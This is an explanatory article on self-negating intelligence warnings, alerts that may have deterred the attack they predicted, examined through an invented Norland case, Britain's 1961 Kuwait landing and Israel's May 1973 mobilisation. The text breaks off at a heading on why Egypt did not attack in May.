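# Self-negating warnings: when a heeded alert may have deterred the event it predicted

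## What a self-negating warning is and how to recognise one

A self-negating warning is a warning that leads its recipients to act in a way that prevents the event it predicted. People who study intelligence and surprise attack often meet this problem, because from outside such a warning looks exactly like a mistaken one.

In an invented case, the intelligence service of a small country, Norland, tells its prime minister on 3 March that a larger neighbour, Sudland, will probably invade within two weeks. Analysts have watched Sudland move tanks by rail towards the border and set up army field hospitals there. The prime minister believes them. On 7 March three Norland brigades reach the border, and an ally lands a squadron of fighters in front of television cameras. On 12 March Sudland puts its tanks back on trains, and its foreign ministry says the deployment was an exercise. Norland's opposition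 calls the warning an expensive blunder, the prime minister replies that the brigades prevented a war, and everything the public has seen fits both accounts.

### The vocabulary

Strategic warning is notice to decision-makers that a serious threat is forming, early enough for them to act. Grabo (1987), a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, distinguishes it in *Warning Intelligence* from tactical warning, which arrives when an attack is under way or so close that the forces "cannot be called back". The distinction is crucial for self-negating warnings because a response can deter an adversary only while the adversary can still call off the attack.

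Writers define types of warning differently. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found that some separate strategic from tactical warning by time (one gives "six months to two years" for the strategic kind), while others go by the breadth of the assessment or the seniority of the person who receives it. The meaning of *unambiguous warning* is also disputed. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College publication, a group of military planners argues about the phrase for more than ninety minutes and disagrees more at the end than at the start.

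An indicator is an observable sign, such as tanks moving by rail, that an adversary may be preparing to act. Analysts began compiling lists of such signs during the crises of the late 1940s, especially the Berlin blockade. Grabo explains that, strictly, the item on the list is the indicator and an actual sighting is an indication, but one word usually works for both.

Indicators mostly show an adversary's capability (what it is able to do) rather than its intention (what it has decided to do), because analysts can count tanks but cannot directly observe decisions. Capability can still be evidence of intention. Grabo held that a massive and sudden build-up, beyond any legitimate defensive need, makes it probable that the country's leaders intend to use the force, or at least expect to need it.

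Two things weaken that inference. Contingency plans are for actions that leaders may never order, so the existence of a plan does not show intention. A coercive display is a show of force meant to win concessions without an attack, and it must resemble preparations for a real attack to be threatening.

Most of the confusion comes from two terms that ordinary speech does not distinguish, "false alarm" and "apparent false alarm". A false alarm is a warning of an event that would not have happened even if nobody had responded. An apparent false alarm is any warning that was not followed by the event, whatever the reason. Norland's warning is an apparent false alarm. Whether it was also a false alarm depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the prime minister had ignored it. PrepareCenter's *Briefing note false alarms and near misses* (2023), which deals with public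 warning systems, reports that people vary widely in what they understand by "false alarm" and sometimes confuse one with a near miss.

### Four explanations for an attack that never came

When a government receives a warning, responds, and sees no attack, one of four things may lie behind the quiet.

| What lay behind the warning | Would an attack have come if nobody had responded? | What the warning was |
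|---|---|---|
| The adversary planned an attack and the response deterred it | Yes | A self-negating warning |
| The adversary planned an attack and dropped it for another reason | No | A false alarm in the strict sense, though the analysts read the intention correctly |
| The adversary staged a coercive display | No | A false alarm about the attack, though the pressure was real |
| The adversary planned nothing | No | A false alarm outright |

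A self-negating warning is hard to recognise when the adversary may have dropped the attack for another reason. Grabo lists many things that can delay a planned offensive, including late supplies, poor coordination between services, bad weather, high tides, soggy ground, a leaked date, third-party offers to mediate, and indecision. Countermeasures by the other side are only one item on her list.

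Her main example is the winter of 1939–40, when Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Some of that winter's warnings came from the deputy of Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, who was passing information to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. These warnings were valid when he gave them but looked false once the predicted date had passed. When the attack came, on 10 May 1940, neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces. So an apparent false alarm may be only a postponed attack, and any verdict on it covers only events up to the day it is made.

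The line between a coercive display and a planned attack is also unclear. A government that masses troops for leverage may not have decided what it will do if the leverage fails, and Grabo describes states that pursue an aim by political means while keeping the military operation as a last resort. Suppose Sudland's president wanted a border district, hoped that Norland would hand it over, and would have sent troops in if the border had been undefended. Norland's brigades then prevented an attack that nobody in Sudland had yet decided to make. On the counterfactual test this case belongs with the deterred attacks, even though "planned" is too strong a word. Grabo points out that a large mobilisation may deter an undecided adversary or may provoke a pre-emptive strike that would otherwise never have come.

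### Three questions, and the evidence for each

A warning was self-negating only if the harm was on its way, the adversary learned of the response in time, and the response changed the adversary's decision. An investigator has to check all three conditions to tell these explanations apart.

The best evidence that the harm was on its way is a record of the decision, such as a dated order to attack or an account of the meeting at which leaders gave it. Without one, an investigator can look for preparations that would be wasteful in an exercise or a bluff. Grabo's questions for analysts in a crisis are just as useful afterwards. Had units left their home stations for forward positions? Was the army requisitioning civilian transport? Had it imposed unusual secrecy? A contingency plan is much weaker evidence, and the weight of even a genuine order depends on who wrote it and for whom.

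Whether the adversary learned of the response in time is the easiest of the three to check, because it is mostly a matter of dates. A response that stayed secret throughout fails this test, however strong it was. Norland's brigades arrived on 7 March. If Sudland's archives one day yield an order of 5 March cancelling the invasion, the brigades' arrival cannot have been the cause. The prime minister's defenders would then have to show that Sudland's spies had reported the brigades' marching orders before the 5th. The investigator therefore needs to know what the adversary's intelligence service was telling its leaders, and when. Grabo recommends that analysts keep chronologies mixing military and political events to reconstruct when an adversary took its decisions. Historians can do the same with both sides' papers.

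The hardest question to answer is whether the response changed the decision. The response must have come before the change, but that order proves little, because a mediator's visit or a quiet concession may have come in the same week as the reinforcement. Good evidence would be reasons that leaders gave in private at the time, or a series of revised orders that follow the reinforcement step by step. Later testimony is weaker, because a leader who backed down has a strong motive to claim he never meant to attack, and a former subordinate may have motives to say the opposite. An investigator can also look at how the same leader behaved on another occasion when nobody responded, but no two crises are similar enough for that to be decisive.

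Grabo wrote that it "rarely can be proved" that adequate forecasting enabled a nation to avert disaster. She added that warning successes go unnoticed even inside government, because "a non-event attracts no attention".

### From Merton's prophecy to Ikani's typology

Sociologists knew of the general mechanism long before these cases. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes a solvent bank that collapses because its depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. The prophecy is false at first, but the reaction to it makes it true. In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because it changes how people behave. Later writers prefer a milder label. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* calls it the "self-defeating prediction" and traces the idea to an article Merton published in 1936.

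Merton's definition is already counterfactual, since it compares what people did with what they would have done "had the prophecy not been made". He remarked that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy will point to events as proof of having been right. After a self-defeating prophecy, events instead seem to refute a forecast that was sound.

Whether a heeded warning turns out wrong depends partly on its wording. If people act on the warning and Sudland does not invade in March, "Sudland will invade" was wrong, but "If we do nothing, Sudland will invade" may still have been right. The forum post *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* distinguishes all-things-considered predictions like the first from conditional warnings like the second. It suggests that people choose the unconditional form because everybody knows some action will be taken, so a warning about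 doing nothing moves few listeners. The unconditional prediction moves more of them, which makes it more likely to turn out wrong.

Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, argued that analysts cannot assess strategic warning forecasts by accuracy alone, without regard to the policy context in which officials make and use them. A self-negating warning illustrates the problem, because it leads a government to change its policy and the new policy stops the event. An accuracy score then penalises the forecast for having been useful. Chan also argued that retrospective case studies contain important biases, and urged caution about after-the-fact explanations of failure.

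Mary McCarthy wrote in the *Defense Intelligence Journal* in 1994 that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms" (quoted in Ikani 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). They appear so because they give decision-makers time to avert, mitigate or deter the threat. The absence of the predicted event is the intended result if, as Proctor (2024) says in *The Warning Renaissance*, intelligence services warn in order to prompt a response that will "address, prevent, or mitigate a threat".

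If McCarthy's line is true, a successful warning will usually look like a false alarm. That does not mean an apparent false alarm was probably a successful warning, because the border also stays quiet when analysts are wrong.

Ikani, a scholar at Leiden University, takes up Chan's caution against hastily labelling episodes as successes or failures and replaces the two labels with a scale. It has five steps, from complete failure through significant failure, a mixed middle grade and near success to full success, and a warning receives a grade on each of three dimensions:

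- The analytical dimension covers how accurately and how early analysts understood the threat.
- The process dimension covers how well the warning travelled through the organisation to people able to act.
- The political dimension covers whether those people took it seriously and weighed it on its substance. They may still reject it, provided they do so on substance.

The grades can differ sharply. For Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, Ikani rates the American agencies' analysis a full success, since they had detected the intrusions into the Democratic National Committee's computers and correctly attributed them as early as 2015. Ikani rates process a significant failure. An FBI agent who called the committee reached only its help desk, and the committee did not cooperate fully until nine months later.

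On this scheme, a warning fully succeeds when decision-makers receive it in time for it to be useful, are receptive to it, understand what outcome it concerns, and know that they are responsible for considering a response. A warning can meet these conditions whether or not the event takes place. Ikani can therefore count the American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as a success, because the Biden administration received them in detail and accepted them, even though the invasion went ahead.

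An assessor can grade process and politics from the warned government's own files, but the analytical grade requires an accurate judgement of the threat. When a warning may have been self-negating and no attack came, the assessor cannot award that grade without first finding out whether an attack was on its way. Ikani's three worked cases (the Covid-19 pandemic in the United Kingdom, the 2016 interference and Russia's annexation of Crimea) all happened, so the reality of the threat was never in doubt. In Norland, an assessor could award full marks for process and politics on 13 March but would have to leave the analytical grade blank, perhaps for decades.

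### Deterrence and mitigation

McCarthy's phrase "avert, mitigate, or deter" covers mechanisms that leave very different evidence. In deterrence, an adversary sees the response and changes its mind, while in mitigation somebody removes the hazard and nobody's mind has to change. Econlib's example of a self-defeating prediction is a case of mitigation. Warnings that population growth would lead to mass starvation helped to spur advances in agricultural productivity, which made the starvation unlikely.

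Mitigation is usually easier to verify than deterrence. If engineers hear that a dam is cracked and repair it, an inspector can examine the crack, calculate the load on the wall and estimate when it would have given way. The inspector doesn't need to know whether an adversary learned of the response in time. Merton noted that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, and what people say about a crack does not change the crack either. Verifying Norland's case means finding out what a few people in Sudland's capital decided, and they have reasons to misreport it.

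Deterrence is also less durable than repair. The dam stays repaired for at least some years, but Sudland may send its tanks back once Norland's brigades have gone home. Deterrence can also provoke the disaster it is meant to prevent, a risk that Norland's prime minister ran and a repair crew does not.

Many military responses work in both ways. Brigades on a border may deter an invasion because the adversary can see them, and would blunt it if deterrence failed. If Norland had secretly laid minefields instead, they would have made an invasion far harder but would not have deterred it.

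## Britain's deployment to Kuwait, 1961

The Kuwait crisis in the summer of 1961 closely resembles the Norland case. Iraq's ruler laid claim to Kuwait, diplomats reported tanks on the move, Britain landed troops, and no invasion followed. Kettle (2018), in *Learning from the History of British Interventions in the Middle East*, quotes the diary of the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, who called the landing "an admirable example of the effective use of a small British force". American diplomats in Iraq could find no sign of the troops the landing was meant to stop. Many of the British files are now open, so historians can follow almost day by day what officials in London believed, but they know much less about what anybody in Baghdad had decided.

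An 1899 treaty let Britain run Kuwait's foreign relations and implied British protection in return. Oil had since made Kuwait more important to Britain. By the early 1960s Kuwait supplied around half of Britain's oil, according to Jones's *The Persian Gulf and British Defence Policy, 1956-1971*, and British oil companies made about £100 million a year there. Neighbouring Iraq had claimed Kuwait in 1938 and again in 1958. In July 1958 Abdul Karim Qasim, an army officer, overthrew Iraq's pro-British monarchy.

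### What the British expected

The British government relied for its agreed view of such threats on the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), made up of senior officials from the Foreign Office, the War Office and the Treasury and the heads of the intelligence agencies. Mobley's *UK Indications and Warning* traces the committee's work on Iraq through declassified papers. After Qasim's coup, the committee judged that he would maintain the claim to Kuwait but would rely on subversion there rather than invade. In March 1959 military planners asked it how an invasion might work, leaving aside how likely one was. The committee replied that Iraq could send at most two brigade groups and a regiment of about 70 tanks. Britain would have at least four days' warning while that force gathered around Basra, the main city of southern Iraq, but might then have little or no warning of the attack.

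If British commanders waited until an invasion force was plainly in place, they would have no time left to respond. They would have to act while it was still gathering, when a few trainloads of tanks could have several explanations.

Operation Vantage, the contingency plan for defending Kuwait, was based on four days' notice. With that notice, two battalions and half a squadron of tanks could be in the country within twenty-four hours. With no notice, two companies would arrive the next day. Distance was one obstacle, and access to airspace was another. Since the Suez crisis of 1956, several Arab states had closed their airspace to British military aircraft, and troops flying from Cyprus needed Turkey's permission.

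The committee continued to think an Iraqi attack unlikely. In a few lines on the question in March 1961, it said that the Iraqi army was capable of little more than internal security and that Qasim was busy mending relations with other Arab states. Only one Iraqi brigade group was based near Kuwait. The committee added that Qasim suffered from "a lack of mental balance" that made his actions unpredictable. On 12 June, a week before Kuwait's independence, it repeated that Iraq was unlikely to risk an attack. It expected an attempted insurrection to come first, and still expected a period of warning.

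### From the letters to the landing

On 19 June 1961 Sir William Luce, the senior British official in the Gulf, exchanged letters with Kuwait's ruler, Amir Abdullah Salim. The letters ended the old treaty and made Kuwait fully independent, and Britain promised to remain ready to help if the Amir asked. Qasim first responded with a terse message that congratulated the Amir on ending the treaty but did not mention independence. On 25 June he told a press conference that Kuwait belonged to Iraq and that he would appoint its ruler as a district governor under Basra.

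The British ambassador in Baghdad, Sir Humphrey Trevelyan, at first took this for sabre-rattling, though he passed on rumours of troop manoeuvres. By 27 June he thought Qasim might have planned an early coup inside Kuwait with military support, perhaps for 14 July, when the usual troop movements for the army's parade marking the 1958 revolution would hide it. Reports of preparations to send armour to Basra also began on 27 June. Trevelyan still hoped that Arab states would provide any defence Kuwait needed, because sending British troops would let Qasim call its independence a sham.

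On 28 June he reported that Qasim meant to build up a striking force at Basra and that the embassy could no longer promise early warning of an attack. He recommended that Britain collect forces nearby, where Qasim could see them, to "help to deter him". London raised the alert that day and ordered HMS Bulwark to leave Karachi for Kuwait at full speed and wait offshore, out of sight. The carrier had a battalion-sized force of Royal Marines and sixteen helicopters aboard.

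Luce's telegram of 29 June was the most alarming of the crisis. He wrote that Qasim had committed himself "publicly and irrevocably", was moving an armoured regiment to join the infantry brigade already near Basra, and would be able to attack within three days. By that estimate, the four days of warning were already running out. That day a landing ship carrying tanks left Bahrain, and the Foreign Office asked Turkey for overflight rights. The Amir meanwhile received the secretary-general of the Arab League, Abdul Khaliq Hassouna, and wished him well on a peace mission to Baghdad.

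On 30 June the reports described armour moving south by rail and road, and the Amir formally asked for British help. Turkey agreed to the flights shortly before midnight, about thirty-seven hours after being asked. At seven the next morning, 1 July, the British commander in the Middle East, Air Marshal Sir Charles Elworthy, put Vantage into effect. The marines began flying ashore from Bulwark at eleven, in a sandstorm, and about 500 had landed within five hours.

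Until 3 July these marines were the only complete major land unit in Kuwait. By 9 July Britain had 5,691 service personnel in the country, and the operation eventually involved about 7,000 from the three services, with 3,000 support staff. Heat disorders put one in ten of the troops who came straight from Britain out of action within five days.

Neither the British nor the Amir wanted British troops to stay long. Kuwait joined the Arab League on 20 July, on the understanding that the Amir would ask the British to leave. British units had already begun to withdraw that month. According to *Kuwait's Foreign Policy (1961-1977)* (Partrick, 2006), an Arab League force of about 2,600, mostly Saudis and Jordanians with smaller Egyptian and Sudanese contingents, arrived in September. It had taken over from the British by October.

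### What the British had to go on

In Iraq, the embassy and the consulate in Basra gathered many specific reports by confronting senior officers, talking to railway officials and interviewing friends and relatives of men in the regiments. They heard that the army had requisitioned railway wagons and ordered large amounts of aviation fuel, and that a senior officer of an armoured regiment had gone to Basra to arrange accommodation for it. According to the reports, Iraq had also formed a task force, named its commander and sent advance parties south from several divisions, and labourers were widening the road from Basra to Kuwait at night. On the civilian side, the housing minister had orders to visit Kuwait and plan housing there, and a finance official had lost his leave because he had to redraw the budget to include Kuwait.

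On paper, these reports do well against Grabo's questions for analysts, since units seemed to be leaving their home stations and the army seemed to be taking over civilian transport. But the British had no photographs or other independent intelligence to support what their informants told them. The civilian signs are also ambiguous, because a government that has just announced an annexation may order a budget for the new province for show, whether or not it intends to invade.

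In *Message From Foreign Secretary Home to Secretary of State Rusk*, sent before the landing, Lord Home told his American counterpart that Qasim was "so nearly mad" that military action could not be ruled out, but that Britain had "no evidence that preparations are taking place". The embassy's reports soon filled that gap. Kettle quotes a less flattering account of the decision from George Hiller, a senior Foreign Office official, who later said that troops went in after people realised that intelligence had "lost track" of an Iraqi squadron. By his account, the government acted because a unit was not where it was expected to be, though the missing squadron could have been anywhere.

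The case that Qasim intended to attack Kuwait rested mostly on ideas about his temperament. The JIC had called him unbalanced in March, Home called him nearly mad, and Luce described him in a telegram as "an unbalanced man whose actions are unpredictable". This is a poor basis for a warning, because if a leader may do anything, the weakness of his army and the isolation he would face no longer count as reasons to expect restraint. Kettle finds that none of the JIC's released assessments clearly separated Iraq's capability from Qasim's intentions, and that the information passed to the Cabinet did not stress that his intentions remained unknown.

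The committee's assessments nonetheless convinced ministers that the risk was high and that an attack might come with almost no notice. Given the four-day rule, that was a defensible reading of uncertain evidence. By their own planning, officials who waited for proof that the regiment had reached Basra would have been too late to respond.

### The regiment nobody could find

The Baghdad station of the Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's foreign intelligence agency, disagreed with the ambassador, Trevelyan. It had long-standing contacts among Iraqi officers and assessed Qasim's announcement as propaganda. Preparations for the 14 July parade also made troop movements at Basra harder to interpret, because they gave the army an innocent reason to move men. Trevelyan knew of the parade but thought it might be cover for an attack. He may have been right, but this reading meant that the parade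 no longer gave him a reason to doubt that an attack was coming.

On 4 July the American ambassador reported that there was still no direct evidence of movement in Baghdad, and the American consul general in Basra had seen no troop movements either. Holsey Handyside, an American diplomat in Iraq, thought Iraq was physically unable to move its armour quickly, because it had too few tank carriers and its railway was so decrepit and so short of flat wagons that moving the tanks to Basra would have taken three months. Philip Talbot, at the State Department, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the British had used more force than the threat justified, and a CIA officer in London demanded the raw intelligence. British officials were embarrassed enough to consider leaking Trevelyan's telegrams to a friendly American correspondent.

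The lack of evidence in Baghdad is more telling than the quiet in Basra on 4 July. That quiet fits either an invasion that nobody had ordered or a regiment that had set out and turned round when the British landed. But a regiment leaving Baghdad in the last days of June would have left before any landing could deter it.

The Royal Air Force's reconnaissance Canberras were routinely flying along the border by 3 July, two days after the landing, so their photographs also could not have shown what the Iraqi army was doing when ministers made their decision. Haze often shortened the range of their cameras. Ministers also approved a flight over Iraq itself in July, but no mission located the tanks for at least several weeks. Luce had reported in his telegram that the regiment was on its way to the Basra area. Six weeks later, in mid-August, the JIC would say only that it had no confirmation of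 the regiment's move to Ad Diwaniyah, about 200 miles short of Basra by rail.

Trevelyan believed that the Iraqi task force had turned back into the interior. If he was right, the 1961 warning was very probably self-negating. But he gave this view in his 1970 memoir, and his own telegrams had brought the British troops in. Mobley cites the memoir but reports no sighting of the retreat, which is hard to establish because nobody has shown that the force set out.

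British commanders did not settle on his version. In October 1961 the Chiefs of Staff thought an armoured regiment was sitting between Basra and Az Zubayr, close to Kuwait, and wrote that its presence "dominates our thinking and planning". In 1962 the JIC recorded that Iraq had moved its tanks north again, from Ad Diwaniyah and the south. So there may well have been Iraqi armour in the south at some point in 1961. If so, it was within reach of Kuwait just as the British were handing over to a much smaller Arab force, and it did not attack. The June warning relied on inferring Iraq's intentions from its tanks, and this weakens that inference.

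### What Qasim wanted

In its fullest assessment, produced on 18 August after the landing, the JIC concluded that Qasim would invade when he believed a "rapid and resounding" success abroad would silence his opponents at home and keep him in power. He would be tempted to strike quickly if the British left before the Arab League force arrived. By 23 November the committee had no doubt that he meant to take Kuwait in the long term, "should the opportunity arise". It thought the most likely attack was an opportunist one by the troops already near the border, with virtually no warning.

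These judgements describe Qasim's disposition but don't establish whether he had ordered anything in June. They also fit the borderline case from Norland of an undecided leader who faces an undefended border. Elworthy argued that much of the August assessment would have been equally valid in June, and blamed the committee for supplying it too late.

In mid-July Trevelyan thought that Qasim had handled the affair ineptly and gained little credit from it. He expected Iraq's claim to Kuwait to last, since even Qasim's bitterest opponents in Iraq believed that the two countries should eventually unite. The 1990 invasion, ordered by a later Iraqi ruler, supports that expectation but is not evidence of what Qasim ordered in 1961.

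The public argument about the landing began within days. On 3 July *Intervention In Kuwait* (1961), an editorial in New Zealand's The Press, supposed that Kuwaiti and British leaders had thought the landing the surest way to make Qasim hesitate. Four days later a writer in The Spectator (1961) found the evidence of an imminent threat too weak to justify landing troops, as distinct from assembling ships in Kuwait Bay. The distinction is a good one, because ships in plain view might have deterred Qasim with less political damage and would have been close to what Trevelyan had asked for on 28 June.

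Partrick is the most explicit sceptic among historians, writing that there was no direct military threat from Iraq in 1961 and that Iraqi forces were not positioned to challenge Kuwait. He relies on Mobley's article and on interviews with former British and Kuwaiti officials. One of them, Abdul-Rahman Al-Ateegi, was a senior official in Kuwait's foreign ministry from 1963 to 1967. He told Partrick in 2005 that the threat "was verbal" and that Qasim "couldn't do anything" because his troops were fighting in the north and south of Iraq.

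The conclusion goes further than this evidence supports. Al-Ateegi was speaking more than forty years later, and he may have confused two periods. In Mobley's account, the Kurdish war in the north begins to limit Iraq's options against Kuwait in the assessments of 1962. Mobley calls the 1961 reports ambiguous and uncorroborated, but he does not say that Iraq was unable to attack. The JIC's August paper described how an infantry brigade, perhaps with the elusive armoured regiment, could cross the border by night and reach Kuwait town within hours. In 1962, however, the committee decided that Iraq would not attack without armour, and on that view the threat in 1961 depended on whether the regiment was available.

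Partrick also draws on Mustafa Alani, author of a 1990 book on Operation Vantage. Alani thought the haste of the British response suggested that its purpose was to forestall an Arab settlement rather than an invasion. Hassouna's mission did lapse once the troops landed. Some of the timing also looks awkward for the British. Their forces were on the move, and the Egyptian and Lebanese press reported them reaching the Gulf, before the Amir asked for them. The Amir relied on British intelligence to judge the danger. John Christie, the intelligence officer who had opened the British station in Kuwait, was giving him daily reports from Baghdad and Basra, which Partrick thinks he was in little position to question. Kuwaiti officials then exaggerated a British account that Partrick regards as already slanted.

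This is good evidence that the British had their own reasons to go in, and Mobley agrees that their Middle East command was "spring-loaded" to enter Kuwait. Ashton (1997), in *A microcosm of decline*, compares the operation with Britain's intervention in Jordan in 1958 and finds that projecting power in the region was a great test of nerve for the British. A government anxious to pass such a test may accept a warning whether it is weak or sound, and a government that believed its ambassador would also have moved ships early. British concerns about oil and memories of Suez therefore don't show what Qasim intended.

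Testimony from the Iraqi side might show whether Qasim planned to invade, but there is very little. Qasim left no known account of his decision, and his opponents overthrew and killed him in February 1963. Ahmad Sadik, an Iraqi air force brigadier, co-wrote *Kuwait "Emergency", 1961* (Cooper, Kuhn and Sadik, 2003), but an account published forty-two years later cannot replace a dated order. Mobley, Kettle, Jones and Partrick work mainly from British, American and Kuwaiti records and recollections, and none of them cites an Iraqi order to invade or to stop.

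### The December alarm

On 21 December 1961, six months after the first scare, the JIC reported that Kuwaiti military sources had detected signs of an impending ground assault. Iraq was said to be planning a large exercise in the south for 23 to 25 December, shipping small arms to Basra, requesting railway wagons and flying near Kuwait. The committee noted that the key source had often been unreliable. On 22 December GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, picked up anomalies in Iraqi army communications, but too few to make a convincing case that Iraq would invade.

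Much as in June, the warning rested on informants' reports of trains and troops, with little to check them against. This time, however, officials questioned it before the government had committed a large force. The British ambassador in Baghdad pointed out that the divisions supposedly taking part in the exercise were widely scattered and had little practice at operating on that scale. On 26 December the Cabinet Office sent commanders an urgent message that Iraq had flown a substantial number of paratroopers to Basra. Luce doubted it because the consulate there, aircraft from Bahrain and the radars in Kuwait had all failed to detect their arrival.

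The military response was modest. Jones records that six transport aircraft and seventy-five soldiers were put on twelve hours' notice, and Partrick mentions a naval mobilisation in the northern Gulf. American officials thought even this unnecessary. On 29 December the assistant secretary of state for the region wrote that the British intelligence did not seem "to indicate any real danger", and that a surprise attack would be extremely difficult for Qasim. He wanted the British to be told of the "sharp cleavage" between the two governments' estimates.

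On 23 December a single reconnaissance aircraft, probably a Canberra, photographed southern Iraq, and the results persuaded the JIC that it could discount "most of the alarmist reports". Officials had approved two more flights but never needed them. The following January Macmillan received a memorandum complaining of "alarmist bazaar rumours" that could lead to embarrassing and expensive troop movements, and requesting a means of checking them. In February he gave Luce authority to order one flight over Iraq at once if he saw signs of an attack. The permission lapsed unless Macmillan renewed it every ninety days.

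The December warning was probably a false alarm, and the flight allows more confidence about that than anyone can have about June. The June warning may still have been accurate, because Qasim had made his claim only days before the June reports, and those came from more places. But the December warning shows that informants in Iraq and Kuwait in 1961 could produce convincing reports of an invasion that was not happening, which is a reason to give the June reports less weight.

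### Did the landing prevent an invasion?

Nobody has shown that Iraq was about to invade Kuwait. The evidence for an invasion consists of Qasim's public claim to the territory, a brigade within reach of the border, and detailed reports about an armoured regiment, which the British could not confirm. The Secret Intelligence Service's reading, the American reports from Baghdad and the December episode all count against a decision to invade, and on balance Qasim had probably not ordered one. It is much harder to rule out that he was waiting to see whether anyone would defend Kuwait, because that required no plan that would have left a trace in June.

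Qasim could have learned of the British response from 1 July, when the landing was public and the BBC announced how many troops and tanks had gone ashore. Trevelyan worried that the figures were small enough to encourage Qasim to "have a bash". Before that day, the navy had kept Bulwark out of sight, and Macmillan had not wanted Britain's assurance to the Amir made public in case it provoked Qasim, but newspapers in the region were already reporting that British forces were on their way. No source dates the Iraqi retreat that Trevelyan described, so it may have come before the landing.

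There is also no evidence that the response changed Qasim's decision. He had other reasons to hold back. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and most of the Arab League opposed him, and the JIC itself thought his army badly trained and poorly supplied. His restraint after the British left in October cannot show what he would have done in July if nobody had come, because Kuwait still had defenders. The Arab force that replaced the British was small, Kuwaiti officials doubted its willingness to fight, and its Egyptian contingent went home in November. But attacking it would have meant firing on soldiers from several Arab states. Britain's promise to the Amir also still stood, and it had stationed a parachute battalion in Bahrain, ready to return.

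## Israel's mobilisation of May 1973

In spring 1973, Israel's intelligence services received reports that Egypt and Syria would attack in mid-May. The Israeli army went on alert and no attack came. The episode enhanced the reputation of the head of military intelligence, who had called war unlikely. Nobody can be sure that Qasim meant to attack Kuwait in 1961, but the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat did go to war, sending his army across the Suez Canal on 6 October 1973 while Syria attacked the Golan Heights.

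In the autumn the same officials had to judge another warning, which came partly from the same spy. The case therefore offers evidence about whether the spring alert prevented an attack and about how an apparent false alarm affected the handling of the next warning.

### The warnings

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. An American-brokered ceasefire stopped the fighting along the Suez Canal in August 1970, but Israel kept the land and diplomacy stalled. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, called 1971 "the Year of Decision", let it pass without attacking, and kept making threats in 1972. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*, Israeli intelligence believed by 1973 that he was "crying wolf".

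In November 1972 sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December and then prepare for a bigger operation. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes a consultation held by the prime minister, Golda Meir, on 1 December. Major General Eli Zeira, the new head of military intelligence, put the chance of Egypt trying to cross the canal at "close to zero". The chief of staff, David Elazar, accepted that estimate but wanted preparations anyway, because Sadat "can do illogical and stupid things". Two days later Meir told her ministers, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." The only decision recorded from that meeting concerned artillery fire at Syrian villages. Within weeks, Israel learned that Sadat had put off his plan for the time being.

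Much of what Israel knew about Sadat's thinking came from Ashraf Marwan, a close aide to Sadat and the son-in-law of the previous president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Coffey (2016), in a review of Uri Bar-Joseph's book *The Angel*, recounts that Marwan approached the Mossad in London in 1970 and offered it Egypt's order of battle, the list of its army's units and their strength. His documents also helped establish what Israeli officers called "the Concept", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it could neutralise Israel's air superiority, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes the Concept as an informal checklist whose main items were long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to prevent Israeli attacks deep inside Egypt.

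In April 1973 Libyan Mirage fighters and Iraqi Hunters arrived in Egypt. The historian Yoav Gelber argues in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) that these aircraft met the Concept's condition, so even officers who believed in the Concept could no longer dismiss war out of hand. Meanwhile, Marwan and other sources reported an attack planned for mid-May.

ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part*, an essay by a former Mossad director, says that the service collected 70 significant warnings from the summer of 1972 onwards, in three waves, the second between late April and early June 1973. The essay defends the Mossad against its critics, but it also says there were few reports of preparations at the front, which weakens the spring warning. The Israelis had a source close to the president but few of the indicators that would normally confirm what he told them, nearly the reverse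 of the British position in 1961.

### Blue-White

Zeira reported the warnings to the cabinet on 24 April and said they came from authoritative sources, but he argued that war in May was unlikely. Shalom (2024) explains that the estimate assumed Egypt knew it was the weaker side and would not start a war it could not win. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* quotes Zeira as saying that Egypt wanted to "inflate the threats of war". He took the preparations for a show of force meant to apply pressure. Meir was less sure that Egypt would act logically, and said that Israel's neighbours "do not always do logical things".

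Elazar, the chief of staff, and Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, began preparing the army for war. Elazar disagreed with Zeira partly about the probability of war, but also about what to do when it was low. In December he had accepted a low estimate and still asked for preparations. He did not expect a defeat. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*, he said at Meir's home on 18 April that Israel was not interested in war, but that if one came he wanted to strike a blow from which the Arab armies would need years to recover. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) records that the next day he also asked the commander of the air force what measures would deter a war.

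The alert, code-named Blue-White, ran from April until mid-August. The army formed new armoured units earlier than planned, moved emergency stores closer to the fronts and improved roads and fortifications. The usual cost estimate comes from a remark attributed to Dayan that each time Sadat made him mobilise, it cost ten million dollars.

Accounts differ on how many reservists Israel called up because of the warning. In the familiar Israeli version, a partial mobilisation of the reserves was among the measures that deterred Egypt and Syria. Gelber, working from the minutes of government and general staff meetings, argues that the reservists were called up for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. He also finds that neither the government nor the generals nor the intelligence community thought war was imminent. Israel shared its information with the White House and the CIA, revised war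 plans down to divisional level and took steps that would matter only in the medium and long run. As a result, the government directed the army to be ready for war at the end of the summer.

A parade made troop movements harder to interpret, as in Baghdad in 1961, but this time the troops belonged to the country receiving the warning. Gelber's evidence of what Israeli leaders believed is strong because it consists of what they said to one another at the time. The evidence of what Egypt concluded from watching them is weaker. Egyptian intelligence could have seen reservists reporting for duty without knowing that they were there to march.

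### Why Egypt did not attack in May

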